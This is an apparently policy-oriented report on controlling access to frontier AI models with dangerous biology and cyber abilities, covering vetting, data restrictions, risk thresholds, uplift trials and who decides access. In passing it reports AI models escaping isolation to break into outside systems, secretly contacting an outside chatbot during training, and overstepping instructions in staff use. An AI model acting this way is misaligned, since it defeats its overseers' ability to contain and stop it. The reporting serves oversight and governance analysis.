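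| 4, high | Learns from dangerous pathogens' genomes and new laboratory data on their variants | Legitimate users with a specific project that needs it | Legitimate users with a reason to use it |

The checks build on one another. The host establishes that a user is legitimate by confirming an email address or phone number and an affiliation with a relevant institution or group. It might also inspect an identity document or hold a video call to establish a reason for access, then look for publications or other signs that the person belongs to the scientific community. It verifies a specific project by examining grant documents or the institution's oversight, or by speaking to a colleague who knows the plans.

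Carter and Butchello allow lighter checks for hosted tools because the host can monitor use and keep safeguards in place. Under their framework, users need only give a reason for access, even to the riskiest hosted tools. Anthropic's project-by-project approval of high-risk work is stricter. The extra caution seems justified because they assign higher risk to tools that work across many organisms or produce new designs, and a frontier model can do both, as well as plan experiments and operate other tools. Companies that make DNA to order are stricter still with dangerous sequences, and often ask for a biosafety officer's signature.

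The framework draws on a workshop and on interviews with developers, funders and other experts. It includes no estimate of how many malicious applicants its checks would catch. Carter and Butchello acknowledge that decisions ultimately depend on good-faith judgement, and that measures of legitimacy often favour rich, established institutions. Some interviewees wanted flexible criteria, and one wanted a person instead of an automated system to assess the evidence. Another warned that some scientists may hesitate to identify themselves because they fear losing funding or being intimidated over their research interests.

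Vetting can exclude obvious impostors and people with no plausible need for access. The claim that it keeps the remaining risk low is still an assumption, and whether it holds depends heavily on monitoring after access is granted.

### Biosecurity Data Levels and other safer routes

Another approach is to restrict the data that would make a biological model dangerous. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, propose five Biosecurity Data Levels, each with stricter controls than the one below it:

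- **BDL-0** covers the vast majority of biological data and has no restrictions.
- **BDL-1** covers the genetic sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus.
- **BDL-2** covers data on traits such as host range and survival in the environment, for virus families that could cause pandemics in animals.
- **BDL-3** covers data on how viruses that infect humans spread, cause disease, evade immunity or resist treatment.
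- **BDL-4** covers data on altered viruses that are more dangerous than the known natural ones, from families likely to cause human pandemics.

The proposal focuses on restricting newly created data before AI developers can obtain it freely. For the most sensitive levels, researchers would work in a trusted research environment. They would send their code to a secure system that holds the data, and only results that pass a check could leave. OpenSAFELY already works this way with health records in England. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for a pathogen causing a major outbreak, when rapid sharing matters most.

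There is some evidence that data controls would work. Evo 2, a genome model, did poorly on tasks involving human viruses when its developers excluded the genomes of viruses like those in BDL-1 from its training data. Further training on viruses that infect humans improved its predictions. But Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models predict how well a virus will do from sequences alone. If such models become good enough, controlling laboratory data on the effects of mutations would achieve much less.

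Data controls would not affect most biologists, including people who design proteins for ordinary drug targets. But they would not remove what a general model has already learned from the published literature, or help a vaccine researcher whose questions a classifier blocks. They work better as an addition to user vetting than as a replacement. Steph Guerra, who led a report on AI and biological weapons for the research organisation RAND, also favours tiered access for legitimate scientists to the most dangerous datasets. Owens (2026) notes in *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* that limiting what is public could slow scientific progress.

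Many biomedical researchers have simpler alternatives to a less restricted model. A chemist checking a compound's purity can use Opus 5, and an epidemiologist collecting virus sequences may need a better search tool more than a better model. A researcher redesigning a virus's surface protein for a vaccine has fewer options. A weaker public model may help, but its classifiers may block some of the work, and waiting for better classifiers could take months.

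Researchers can also use open models, though this is no safer for the public. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 379 of BioTIER's 398 restricted prompts, and combining it with five other models raised the total only to 388. Open models trail closed ones by about four months in general ability. If the same gap holds in biology, a legitimate researcher blocked from a closed model loses about four months of progress, and a malicious one is delayed by about as long. The benchmark does not establish whether DeepSeek's answers were correct, so its results may exaggerate how easily either researcher could do without the closed model.

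The case for an exemption is strong for a minority of biomedical researchers, mainly those who work with pathogens, toxins or molecular design. Better tools or an ordinary subscription would probably give other researchers most of the benefit.

### Four objections to access

Experts such as professional virologists gain the most from a model that can give expert-level advice, because they have the laboratory skills to use it. Vetting selects for these skills, which a novice with dangerous instructions would still lack.

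Supporters reply that legitimate experts also gain the most, and that Anthropic has judged its models to be below CB-2, its threshold for helping experts develop new biological weapons. Guerra likewise told Owens that AI has not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds in biology. This reply works for current models but could fail with the next one, so developers should reconsider approvals when they release a much stronger model. OpenAI instead carries its GPT-Rosalind approvals over to later models in the series.

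**People steal and share accounts.** Even careful vetting of the original account holder doesn't help if someone else is using the account. In one of the cases Anthropic reported in September, an orthopoxvirus researcher used a reseller's account that more than a dozen other customers also used.

Bloomfield and colleagues suggest several defences for sensitive data that would also suit hosted models. Users can log in with a physical security key, and the host can cap the volume of use and look for unusual patterns, such as a login from an unexpected country. The host can notice such patterns without reading the content, so drug companies that want to keep their research secret may find this monitoring easier to accept. Its main weakness is false alarms, since there is little data on what normal use looks like. Security keys are the easiest of these defences to adopt, although two colleagues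 can still share one.

Some approved users will have harmful aims. Marshall and colleagues point out that intent is harder to verify than identity. A researcher's intentions can also change after approval.

Supporters can reply that a malicious insider at a virology laboratory already has training, equipment and perhaps pathogens, so a model increases the danger less than it would for someone starting with nothing. Approving access for a single project also makes unrelated requests stand out, and a sudden burst of activity shortly before someone leaves a job is a useful warning. But neither sign would expose an insider whose harmful work closely resembles the approved project. Supporters answer this objection least well, and it is a good reason to keep the most dangerous set of questions closed to everyone.

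**Accidents may rise with the volume of research.** Vetting researchers for good intentions does little to prevent honest mistakes. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, by the AI policy researchers Bhuvana Sudarshan and Rebecca Hersman, argues that AI will let more people carry out more ambitious experiments, which may increase the total number of accidents. Sudarshan and Hersman are particularly concerned about hobbyists, new companies and poorly funded laboratories that handle dangerous materials without proper safety systems.

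They propose requiring a biosafety certificate or similar assurance before anyone can use a model with sufficiently dangerous biological abilities, rather than having companies refuse access. They also want a central register of accidents and near misses, and rules for when automated laboratories must stop an experiment for review. Certification would add little to the cost of vetting for universities that already have biosafety committees. Small laboratories would find it harder, so funders might need to pay for their training. Refusing access would not stop the growth in experiments, because public models also speed up laboratory work.

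### An illustrative calculation

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10,000 people apply for access and five of them intend misuse. If vetting rejects four of those five, along with 10 percent of the legitimate applicants, the developer approves about 9,000 people, including one who intends misuse.

Let B be the average benefit from each legitimate researcher's access, and H the expected added harm from one approved misuser. H is the probability that the misuser causes harm because of the model, multiplied by the size of the harm. Access is worthwhile if

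H < 9,000 × B.

For example, if access is worth $10,000 to each of 9,000 researchers, the total benefit is $90 million. If the only possible harm is a disaster costing $1 trillion, the benefit exceeds the expected harm only if the misuser's chance of causing the disaster with the model's help is below about 1 in 11,000. Someone who thinks society should pay extra to avoid catastrophes would require an even lower chance.

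Without vetting, the developer would approve all 10,000 applicants, including five misusers, and the limit on H would be about 2,000 × B. With vetting, the benefits of access can therefore outweigh 4.5 times as much harm per misuser, even though vetting turns away 1,000 legitimate researchers. The next table changes one or two assumptions at a time.

| Scenario | Access pays if H is below |
|---|---|
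| Vetting as described | 9,000 × B |
| Monitoring also prevents half the harm | 18,000 × B |
| Narrower access removes 80% of the harm and 20% of the benefit | 36,000 × B |
| Both monitoring and narrower access | 72,000 × B |
| Vetting rejects only one of the five misusers | 2,250 × B |
| 50 applicants intend misuse instead of five | 900 × B |

(H is the expected harm before any reduction from monitoring or narrower access.)

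Narrower access helps most in this example because it removes much more harm than benefit. Keeping BioTIER's most dangerous set closed while opening the dual-use set might have a similar effect. If a badly drawn limit instead removed 80 percent of the benefit and only 20 percent of the harm, access would be worthwhile only if H were below 2,250 × B.

Stolen accounts could matter as much as the applicants' intentions. If thieves took over one in every thousand approved accounts, they would control nine. If just one of those reached somebody who intended biological misuse, there would be two misusers, and the limit would fall to 4,500 × B. Each legitimate researcher also brings some risk of an accident, and the expected harm from accidents must be subtracted from B. If that harm equalled half of B, it alone would lower the limit to 4,500 × B. If it exceeded B, access would do more harm than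 good even if no applicant had harmful aims.

Nobody knows the most important inputs, but developers could measure some of them. They could give some approved laboratories access immediately and others six months later, then compare the laboratories' progress to estimate B. Testers could submit realistic false applications to find out how many are approved. The share of applicants who intend misuse is much harder to estimate, because those who hide it successfully never appear in the data. If the figure of five in 10,000 is wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the limit on H could be anywhere from about 900 × B to 90,000 × B. H is probably the most uncertain input, since it depends on a rare event that no experiment can safely reproduce.

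## What evidence access decisions rest on

AI companies have to estimate how dangerous a less restricted model would be from indirect evidence. They run automated tests of what a model knows and ask experts to try to get dangerous help from it. Sometimes they compare people who have the model with people who don't. They also test their safeguards and look for misuse after release. OpenAI also draws on outside research, market analysis and investigations of serious incidents, according to its *Frontier Governance Framework*. A company uses all this evidence to judge whether its model has crossed a capability threshold in its safety policy.

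### The thresholds and where models stand

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels, High and Critical, for each danger the company tracks. In biology, they correspond roughly to CB-1 and CB-2. OpenAI does not release a model that reaches High until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. A model that reaches Critical also needs such safeguards during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it.

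OpenAI first treated a model as High in biology in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT's agent. It gave its first Critical rating, for cybersecurity, to Astra on 1 September 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that the model, given the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Just over two months earlier, OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol below Critical.

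Anthropic has given several recent models the same formal rating:

| Model | Anthropic's judgement | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | CB-1, not CB-2 | Anyone |
| Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | CB-1, not CB-2, but "much less clear" than for earlier models | Approved users, with a public version (Fable 5) that blocks most biology |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | CB-1, not CB-2, with some uncertainty | Approved users, with a public version (Fable 5.1) that blocks professional biology |

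The rating alone can't explain who gets access, since Anthropic sells Opus 5 to everyone, with much narrower biology safeguards. Anthropic gave a better explanation when it released Mythos 5, writing that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

That admission might have counted as crossing CB-2 under an older definition. *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in company policies, records that Anthropic used to define CB-2 by whether a model could assist moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Under version 3.3 of the policy, a model crosses CB-2 only if it can stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic called the change a clarification and described it in the system card for Claude Opus 4.8. It published the card on 28 May 2026, less than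 two weeks before it released Mythos 5.

There is good reason to prefer the new definition, because "assist" in the old one is vague enough to cover a good search engine. But a model could easily meet the old definition but not the new one, so "below CB-2" is now less reassuring. Anthropic could add levels between CB-1 and CB-2, each tied to a particular obstacle, such as designing a new toxin or getting an altered virus to grow. Outsiders could then see more easily why it had tightened or loosened access.

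### Automated tests and expert red-teaming

Most automated tests are sets of questions with known answers. In the model reports Epoch AI examined, these benchmarks made up about 40 percent of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations, 50 percent of OpenAI's and 80 percent of Google DeepMind's. They take little work to repeat and are the easiest way to compare models from different years or companies.

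Benchmarks can rule out danger more reliably than they can prove it. If a model fails basic troubleshooting questions after a serious attempt to get its best performance, it probably can't guide anyone through making a virus. Few frontier models still fail such questions. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. But a high score doesn't show whether a person could use the answers. Experts write the questions in technical language, and a novice might not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong.

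In expert red-teaming, specialists question a model at length and try to get help that would advance a weapon. They can follow up vague answers and recognise when a convincing plan would fail in the laboratory. They can also judge original ideas, which have no answer key, so Anthropic relies mostly on experts to decide whether a model has reached CB-2. However, the result depends on the judgement of a few people and on how well they use the model, so an excellent virologist who writes poor prompts may conclude that a dangerous model is harmless.

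### Uplift trials

In a controlled uplift trial, researchers give a randomly chosen group of participants a model, limit the others to the internet, and compare the groups' results. *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a small laboratory pilot and a set of attack-planning trials. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial so far, and *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports a study of novices working at a computer. The table also includes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory and a trial that Anthropic ran with experts before announcing Mythos Preview.

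| Trial | Participants | Task | Result with a model, compared with the internet alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 | 8 | Basic laboratory procedures | No evidence of uplift |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Number not published | Up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon | Much higher scores and fewer critical failures |
| Los Alamos, 2025 | 10 novices | Making bacteria produce a precursor of insulin | Slightly better, but not statistically significant |
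| Hong and colleagues, 2025 | 153 novices | Eight weeks of laboratory work modelling the construction of a virus | 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% |
| Zhang, 2026 | Novices | Eight sets of biosecurity-related computer tasks | 4.16 times as accurate |
| Anthropic, 2026 | 33 biologists at doctoral level | Written plans for dangerous virology work | Scores of 0.64, compared with 0.37 |

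Models helped a great deal with writing and calculation tasks and much less with tasks done by hand. In Zhang's study, novices with a model beat experts limited to the internet on three of the four task sets that had expert scores. But the models often did better alone than with a novice using them, so a user skilled at working with models might gain more than the trial measured.

The trial by Hong and colleagues comes closest to the situation that worries people. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. They gave 77 of them the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off, and blocked the other 76 from using AI. Everyone had 39 four-hour sessions in a working laboratory. The researchers set goals but gave no instructions, and participants had to pick the right materials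 from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus of the kind used in gene therapy.

Four people with models completed all three core tasks, and so did five without. With so few successes, the result is compatible with models cutting the completion rate by three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues had expected many more people to succeed, about 40 percent with models and 19 percent without. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial therefore does not show that the models gave no uplift.

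The partial results suggest a modest benefit. In the cell task, 68.8 percent of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. The model group had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks after the trial and estimated that models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models were least useful for assembling DNA, where they often gave wrong sequences. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

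This is decent evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn novices into virologists, but weak evidence about Mythos 5.2, since the participants used models such as Claude Opus 4 and o3. Hong and colleagues also provided the laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain.

Uplift in a trial does not translate directly into risk either. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports a survey in which forecasters estimated that the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would double if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. Nobody can test that estimate, but it gives developers a rough way to connect a laboratory result to the harm they want to prevent.

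The most important missing evidence for access programs is a similar laboratory trial with trained biologists. Results for novices help a company decide how strict its public safeguards should be, but the applicants for access are professionals. Anthropic's trial with 33 professionals suggests that a model can substantially improve their written plans, although the graders considered none of the plans fully workable. It is unknown whether the improvement would carry over to the laboratory.

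### The outside review of Mythos 5.1

In September 2026, outside reviewers examined the public evidence behind Anthropic's judgement that Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2. They agreed that it probably does. But they thought evaluations this shallow would not be good enough for stronger models, and raised three objections.

Their first objection was that the case relied too heavily on a small number of people. Most of it rested on specialists questioning the model and finding that it failed to show good strategic judgement, produce expert-level ideas and give well-calibrated technical advice. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part in these evaluations, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons.

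Suppose a share p of all qualified experts would find that a model gives them dangerous uplift. If a company picks three experts independently, the chance that none of them finds any is (1 − p)³, which is 5 percent when p is 0.63. So if all three report no uplift, the company can say with 95 percent confidence only that fewer than 63 percent of experts would find some.

| Experts asked, all finding no uplift | 95% upper bound on the share who would find some |
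|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |

These bounds are optimistic because the experts are not independent. The same company selects them, trains them to use the model and sets the time limit, so they may all miss the same thing. A share as low as 5 percent could still matter, since an attack needs only one team that knows how to use the model well. But few people have the relevant expertise, so Anthropic could not easily recruit 59 of them. It would probably learn more from a small panel by giving the model to a random half of the experts, as in an uplift trial, than by asking all of them for an opinion.

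The reviewers also suspected that Anthropic had not elicited the model's full ability on one automated test, which involves modelling and designing RNA sequences. Human participants had two to three hours. Mythos 5.1 had two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and a million tokens, which would cost about $50 at Fable 5.1's price. The reviewers assumed a specialist would earn $150 to $250 an hour, and estimated that the humans had two to ten times the model's resources. Models often do better on hard problems when they can work for longer, so Anthropic could resolve the question by publishing scores for several budgets. The reviewers also said that Anthropic had added no new automated test for CB-2 since May.

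The reviewers' last objection was the lack of an outside check. Anthropic had let third parties examine an almost final version of the model for other dangers, such as acting on its own, but it disclosed no such assessment for chemical and biological weapons. The reviewers had seen only public material. They wanted an assessor to see all the private data behind the decision, question the company about it and publish a conclusion. They cited SecureBio's review of a recent Anthropic risk report as an example to follow.

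Outside reviewers with access to non-public material can also find gaps in a company's argument about risk. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR used such material to check Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. METR decided that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this conclusion. That does not mean the risk is high, but a company needs to know about such gaps when deciding whom to give a model to.

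### Tests of safeguards and records of misuse

Whether a CB-1 model is safe to sell depends on its safeguards, so companies test those separately, with benchmarks such as BioTIER and with hired attackers. These tests can estimate how much skill and time a known kind of attack takes, but they can't rule out a better attack. Much of the evidence is private, including whatever led the US government to suspend Fable 5 in June.

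Testing a classifier also doesn't help if the classifier isn't running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one such lapse, which Anthropic itself disclosed. The company then had Claude Sonnet 5 search every human message from the affected period for harmful biology. The search flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757, and 378 of the remaining 440 came from red-teaming. Staff read the other 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found a few conversations with possible dual-use content but no clearly concerning misuse.

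Searching the logs was the right response, but staff read too few of the red-teaming transcripts. Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of its contractors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough, so such a person would have been easiest to overlook in those transcripts. If the 30 that staff read came from the 378 flagged ones, finding nothing in them is still consistent, at 95 percent confidence, with up to about 34 concerning transcripts among the rest, and staff could have read all 378 in a few days.

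Records of actual misuse have an advantage over tests because they concern real people with real aims. Anthropic's September report on covert users showed that scientists were willing to use resellers and disguised networks to get help with dual-use biology, which no benchmark could have revealed. But these records cover only the people a company catches, so they don't give a reliable rate of misuse. They are also easy to misread. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* stated that researchers had used the models to develop biological weapons, which Anthropic had not claimed.

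The absence of known misuse is weak evidence that a rare disaster won't happen. If a program runs for a year with 9,000 approved users and no known misuse, that is good evidence against frequent, clumsy abuse, but almost no evidence about whether one careful person is preparing an attack.

### Safety cases and OpenAI's three stages

No single kind of evidence is enough to decide whether to give someone access, so a company has to combine several kinds. It can do this in a safety case, which OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* defines as a comprehensive, structured, evidence-based argument about risk. Aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries already use safety cases. OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which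 a model learns from feedback on its attempts. It described full safety cases as an aspiration, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

OpenAI's guidelines concern training, but the method would suit access programs too. To argue that approved virologists can safely use a model without its ordinary biology blocks, for example, a company would have to support several narrower claims: that vetting stops most impostors, that the model still refuses the most dangerous requests, and that monitoring would catch a stolen account before the thief learned much. Each claim needs its own evidence, such as the results of fake applications for the claim about vetting. If the company has tested the refusals thoroughly but has never sent itself a fake application, a reader of the safety case can see that gap immediately, whereas a list of good benchmark scores would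 not show it.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) also divides a model's life into three stages. The details below come from a Japanese news report on the document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

| Stage | How people use the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Training and testing in isolated systems | Isolation and monitoring |
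| Staff use | Employees' everyday work, with access to the internet, internal messages and source code | The model's trained behaviour, classifiers and monitoring |
| Release | Individuals and organisations outside OpenAI | The model's trained behaviour, classifiers and investigations afterwards |

Before an OpenAI model moves to the next stage, it must pass a safety review that covers both the model and its safeguards. To leave isolation, it must pass tests of whether it behaves as intended and whether its reasoning is easy to monitor. Some of these tests replay employees' past programming sessions to see what the new model would do. Before staff can use the model, the biology and cyber classifiers must be in place, in the same configuration as for the public. Before release, OpenAI runs further evaluations, publishes a system card and reviews the warnings that monitoring produced during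 staff use. It also gives its most capable models to outside testers.

OpenAI tightened these rules after an incident in July, when one of its models escaped isolation during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face. In a smaller failure on 20 September, a model in training found a way to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the training job. It has since built a system that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

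The staff stage produces evidence that earlier tests can't. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures*, reports that monitored use of a model inside OpenAI exposed bad behaviour that the company's existing tests had missed. The model could work by itself for long periods, which gave it more chances to do things its users did not want. This evidence is much less useful for decisions about biology access. Employees using a model to write code will reveal whether it oversteps its instructions, but hardly any of them will try to make a pathogen with it.

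OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends which safeguards a model needs. Senior management can accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions. In November the company also began a pilot with outside assessors, described in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, but it still makes the final decision to release a model.

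## Who should decide who gets access

Controlling who can use a model involves three decisions: whether to release it, which of its capabilities need approval, and which applicants to approve. Each requires different knowledge. Deciding on release means weighing the benefits and dangers for everybody, including people who will never use the model. Deciding which capabilities need approval takes expertise in the field, since a virologist or a security tester is more likely than a programmer to know where routine work becomes dangerous. Approving an applicant takes facts about one organisation, its staff and its project.

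People often confuse the three, as in the dispute over whether GPT-5.6 needed government approval. The White House official who said it didn't was talking about the release, while Sam Altman's memo to staff was about the choice of first customers, so both could be right.

### Who decided in 2026

| Case | Whether to release | Which capabilities need approval | Which applicants to approve |
|---|---|---|---|
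| Claude Mythos Preview, April | Anthropic | Anthropic (the whole model) | Anthropic |
| GPT-Rosalind, April | OpenAI | OpenAI (the whole model) | OpenAI |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 at launch, 9 June | Anthropic | Anthropic (cybersecurity, biology and chemistry) | Anthropic |
| Mythos 5 from 26 June | Commerce Department | Commerce Department (the whole model) | Commerce Department, by list |
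| GPT-5.6 preview, 26 June | OpenAI, limited at the White House's request | OpenAI and the White House (the whole model) | OpenAI sent names, and officials approved them or gave feedback |
| Anthropic's Specialized Access for cybersecurity, October | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic, with the US government |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro weights, November | Moonshot | None (Moonshot removed some training data instead) | Nobody |

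Developers made most of the decisions about release and about which capabilities to restrict. The US government had most influence over the choice of users. Its June list restored access to Mythos 5 for more than 100 companies and institutions, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026). In *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, Constantin (2026) wrote in July that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models. For a few weeks, that was a fair description of access to the models best at hacking. By October, officials had a stated role only in the most restricted of Anthropic's three cybersecurity tiers. No independent body made any of the decisions in the table.

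### What the law requires

The main AI laws in the European Union, California and New York don't require developers to get approval before releasing a model, and they don't specify which users developers should accept.

European officials have the most power. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, reduce the risks, secure the weights and report serious incidents. The European Commission can demand documents, run its own evaluations, ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine developers that don't comply. The Commission can act against a dangerous release on published legal grounds, but it can't make an American company offer a model in Europe.

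California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report on each new frontier model when they release it, and tell the state about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, with similar duties and a 72-hour limit for reporting incidents. The legislature first passed a stricter version, which prohibited the release of a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That clause would have given the state a say over release, but it was removed in negotiations with the governor.

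Both state laws may be short-lived. The White House has proposed overriding state AI laws without creating a new regulator, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). The US House of Representatives' discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), however, contains federal provisions on transparency and independent verification.

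### Developers as deciders

A developer knows its model better than anyone else. The developer can read the logs, see which harmless requests its classifiers block, and correct a mistake the same day. Anthropic aims to answer ordinary security applicants within two days, which few public agencies could match.

But developers have money at stake in all three decisions. They earn more by releasing early and approving more applicants, and they can protect themselves by refusing competitors, as critics suspected when Anthropic limited help with AI research. Four of Project Glasswing's eleven launch partners (Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia) had invested in Anthropic or agreed to. All four would probably have qualified under any sensible criteria because so many people depend on their products, but a public agency with a similar conflict of interest would have to explain its choices.

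Developers can reply that a company whose model helped cause a disaster would lose customers and face lawsuits, so it has a strong reason to be careful. This is a good answer to the worry about reckless approvals, but it doesn't address wrongful refusals, because a company loses almost nothing by turning away a two-person start-up in Nairobi.

Developers also lack secret information about threats. Anthropic could not tell the purpose of the chikungunya research at a military institute, and passed its findings to governments that might know more.

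### National governments as deciders

Governments can check applicants against intelligence that companies don't have, and can test models on systems companies aren't allowed to access. In one US government test, Mythos found vulnerabilities in classified systems within hours, according to *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (2026). Governments also have a better claim than companies to decide what risks the public should bear, because voters can remove them and courts can overrule them.

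The US and UK testing institutes, CAISI and AISI, supply much of the technical expertise. They depend on developers to share models before release, and others use their results to make decisions.

The June directive, which excluded people by nationality on unpublished evidence, is the obvious reason not to let a government decide who gets access. Governments have conflicts of interest too. The NSA and other US agencies have tested Mythos for digital espionage as well as for defence. An agency that wants to use a model to break into foreign computers could have a reason to delay giving it to the people who defend those computers.

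A legislature could reduce these problems by giving the decision to an agency that does no spying and letting courts review that agency's decisions. Congress has not done this, so the case for government control depends on an agency that does not yet exist.

### Allied countries and RUSI's argument

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute before release. Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the administration wanted the US to review them first "because they're American companies". It also wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners got the models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Kelly (2026) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that it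 was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the institute.

The administration had reversed its request by 11 October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). If it had not, Americans would have lost out too, because AISI had provided the best independent check on Mythos Preview in April.

Other allies started from a weaker position. European governments and EU institutions had demanded access to Mythos for months before the NATO summit in July, and at first only a few countries, including the UK, could even evaluate it.

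Louise Marie Hurel, a researcher at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, sees these events as part of a wider pattern. In RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, written after the June directive, she calls this pattern the "securitisation" of access to AI. In security studies, the term means treating an issue as a threat so grave that a small group may decide it by exceptional measures, without the debate and disclosure of ordinary politics.

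Hurel accepts that frontier models matter to national security and that there are good reasons for tiers of access. Her objection is that nobody outside can see who sets the tiers or on what criteria, and that people on the wrong side of the line have no recourse. She contrasts the secret threshold in Trump's June order with the EU's power to examine models, which has a published basis in law. She expects three consequences:

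- **Fragmentation.** Each company and government sets its own terms, and outside evaluators still have no agreed standard for how much access they need.
- **Exclusion.** Countries that can lose a model overnight invest in their own or turn to open weights, many of them Chinese. Singapore's national programme already builds on Alibaba's Qwen.
- **Capture.** Without a common standard, each company negotiates with Washington alone. One that wants government contracts, or has recently been in a dispute with the Pentagon, as Anthropic had, is in a poor position to refuse a "voluntary" request.

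The evidence for capture is good, since OpenAI agreed to a limited preview that it said it did not want as a long-term practice. The evidence for exclusion is more mixed. Foreign users got Fable back within three weeks, and Britain regained early access for its testers. Even before June, many countries had commercial and linguistic reasons to build their own models. But the US government restored access much as it had removed it, without a published rule that an ally could rely on next time. That supports Hurel's complaint about procedure, even where her prediction looks too gloomy.

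### Auditors and the White House accord

The Trump administration has so far preferred to have companies supervise themselves, with outside auditors checking. On 29 September Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

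1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and oversees the response.

The accord created no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

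The companies agreed on dates in December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

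Companies therefore have to hire their auditors a month before the standards for the controls are due. The auditors have no deadline for finishing. None of the four layers covers who may use a model, and Amazon, the developer of Ergo, is not among the signatories.

An outside auditor could do more than the accord calls for. It has no sales to lose when a company delays a release, and it could check an access program directly, for example by drawing 100 approvals and 100 refusals at random and seeing whether the company had followed its own criteria. That would show whether the company was refusing small or foreign applicants who offered the same evidence it accepted from large American ones.

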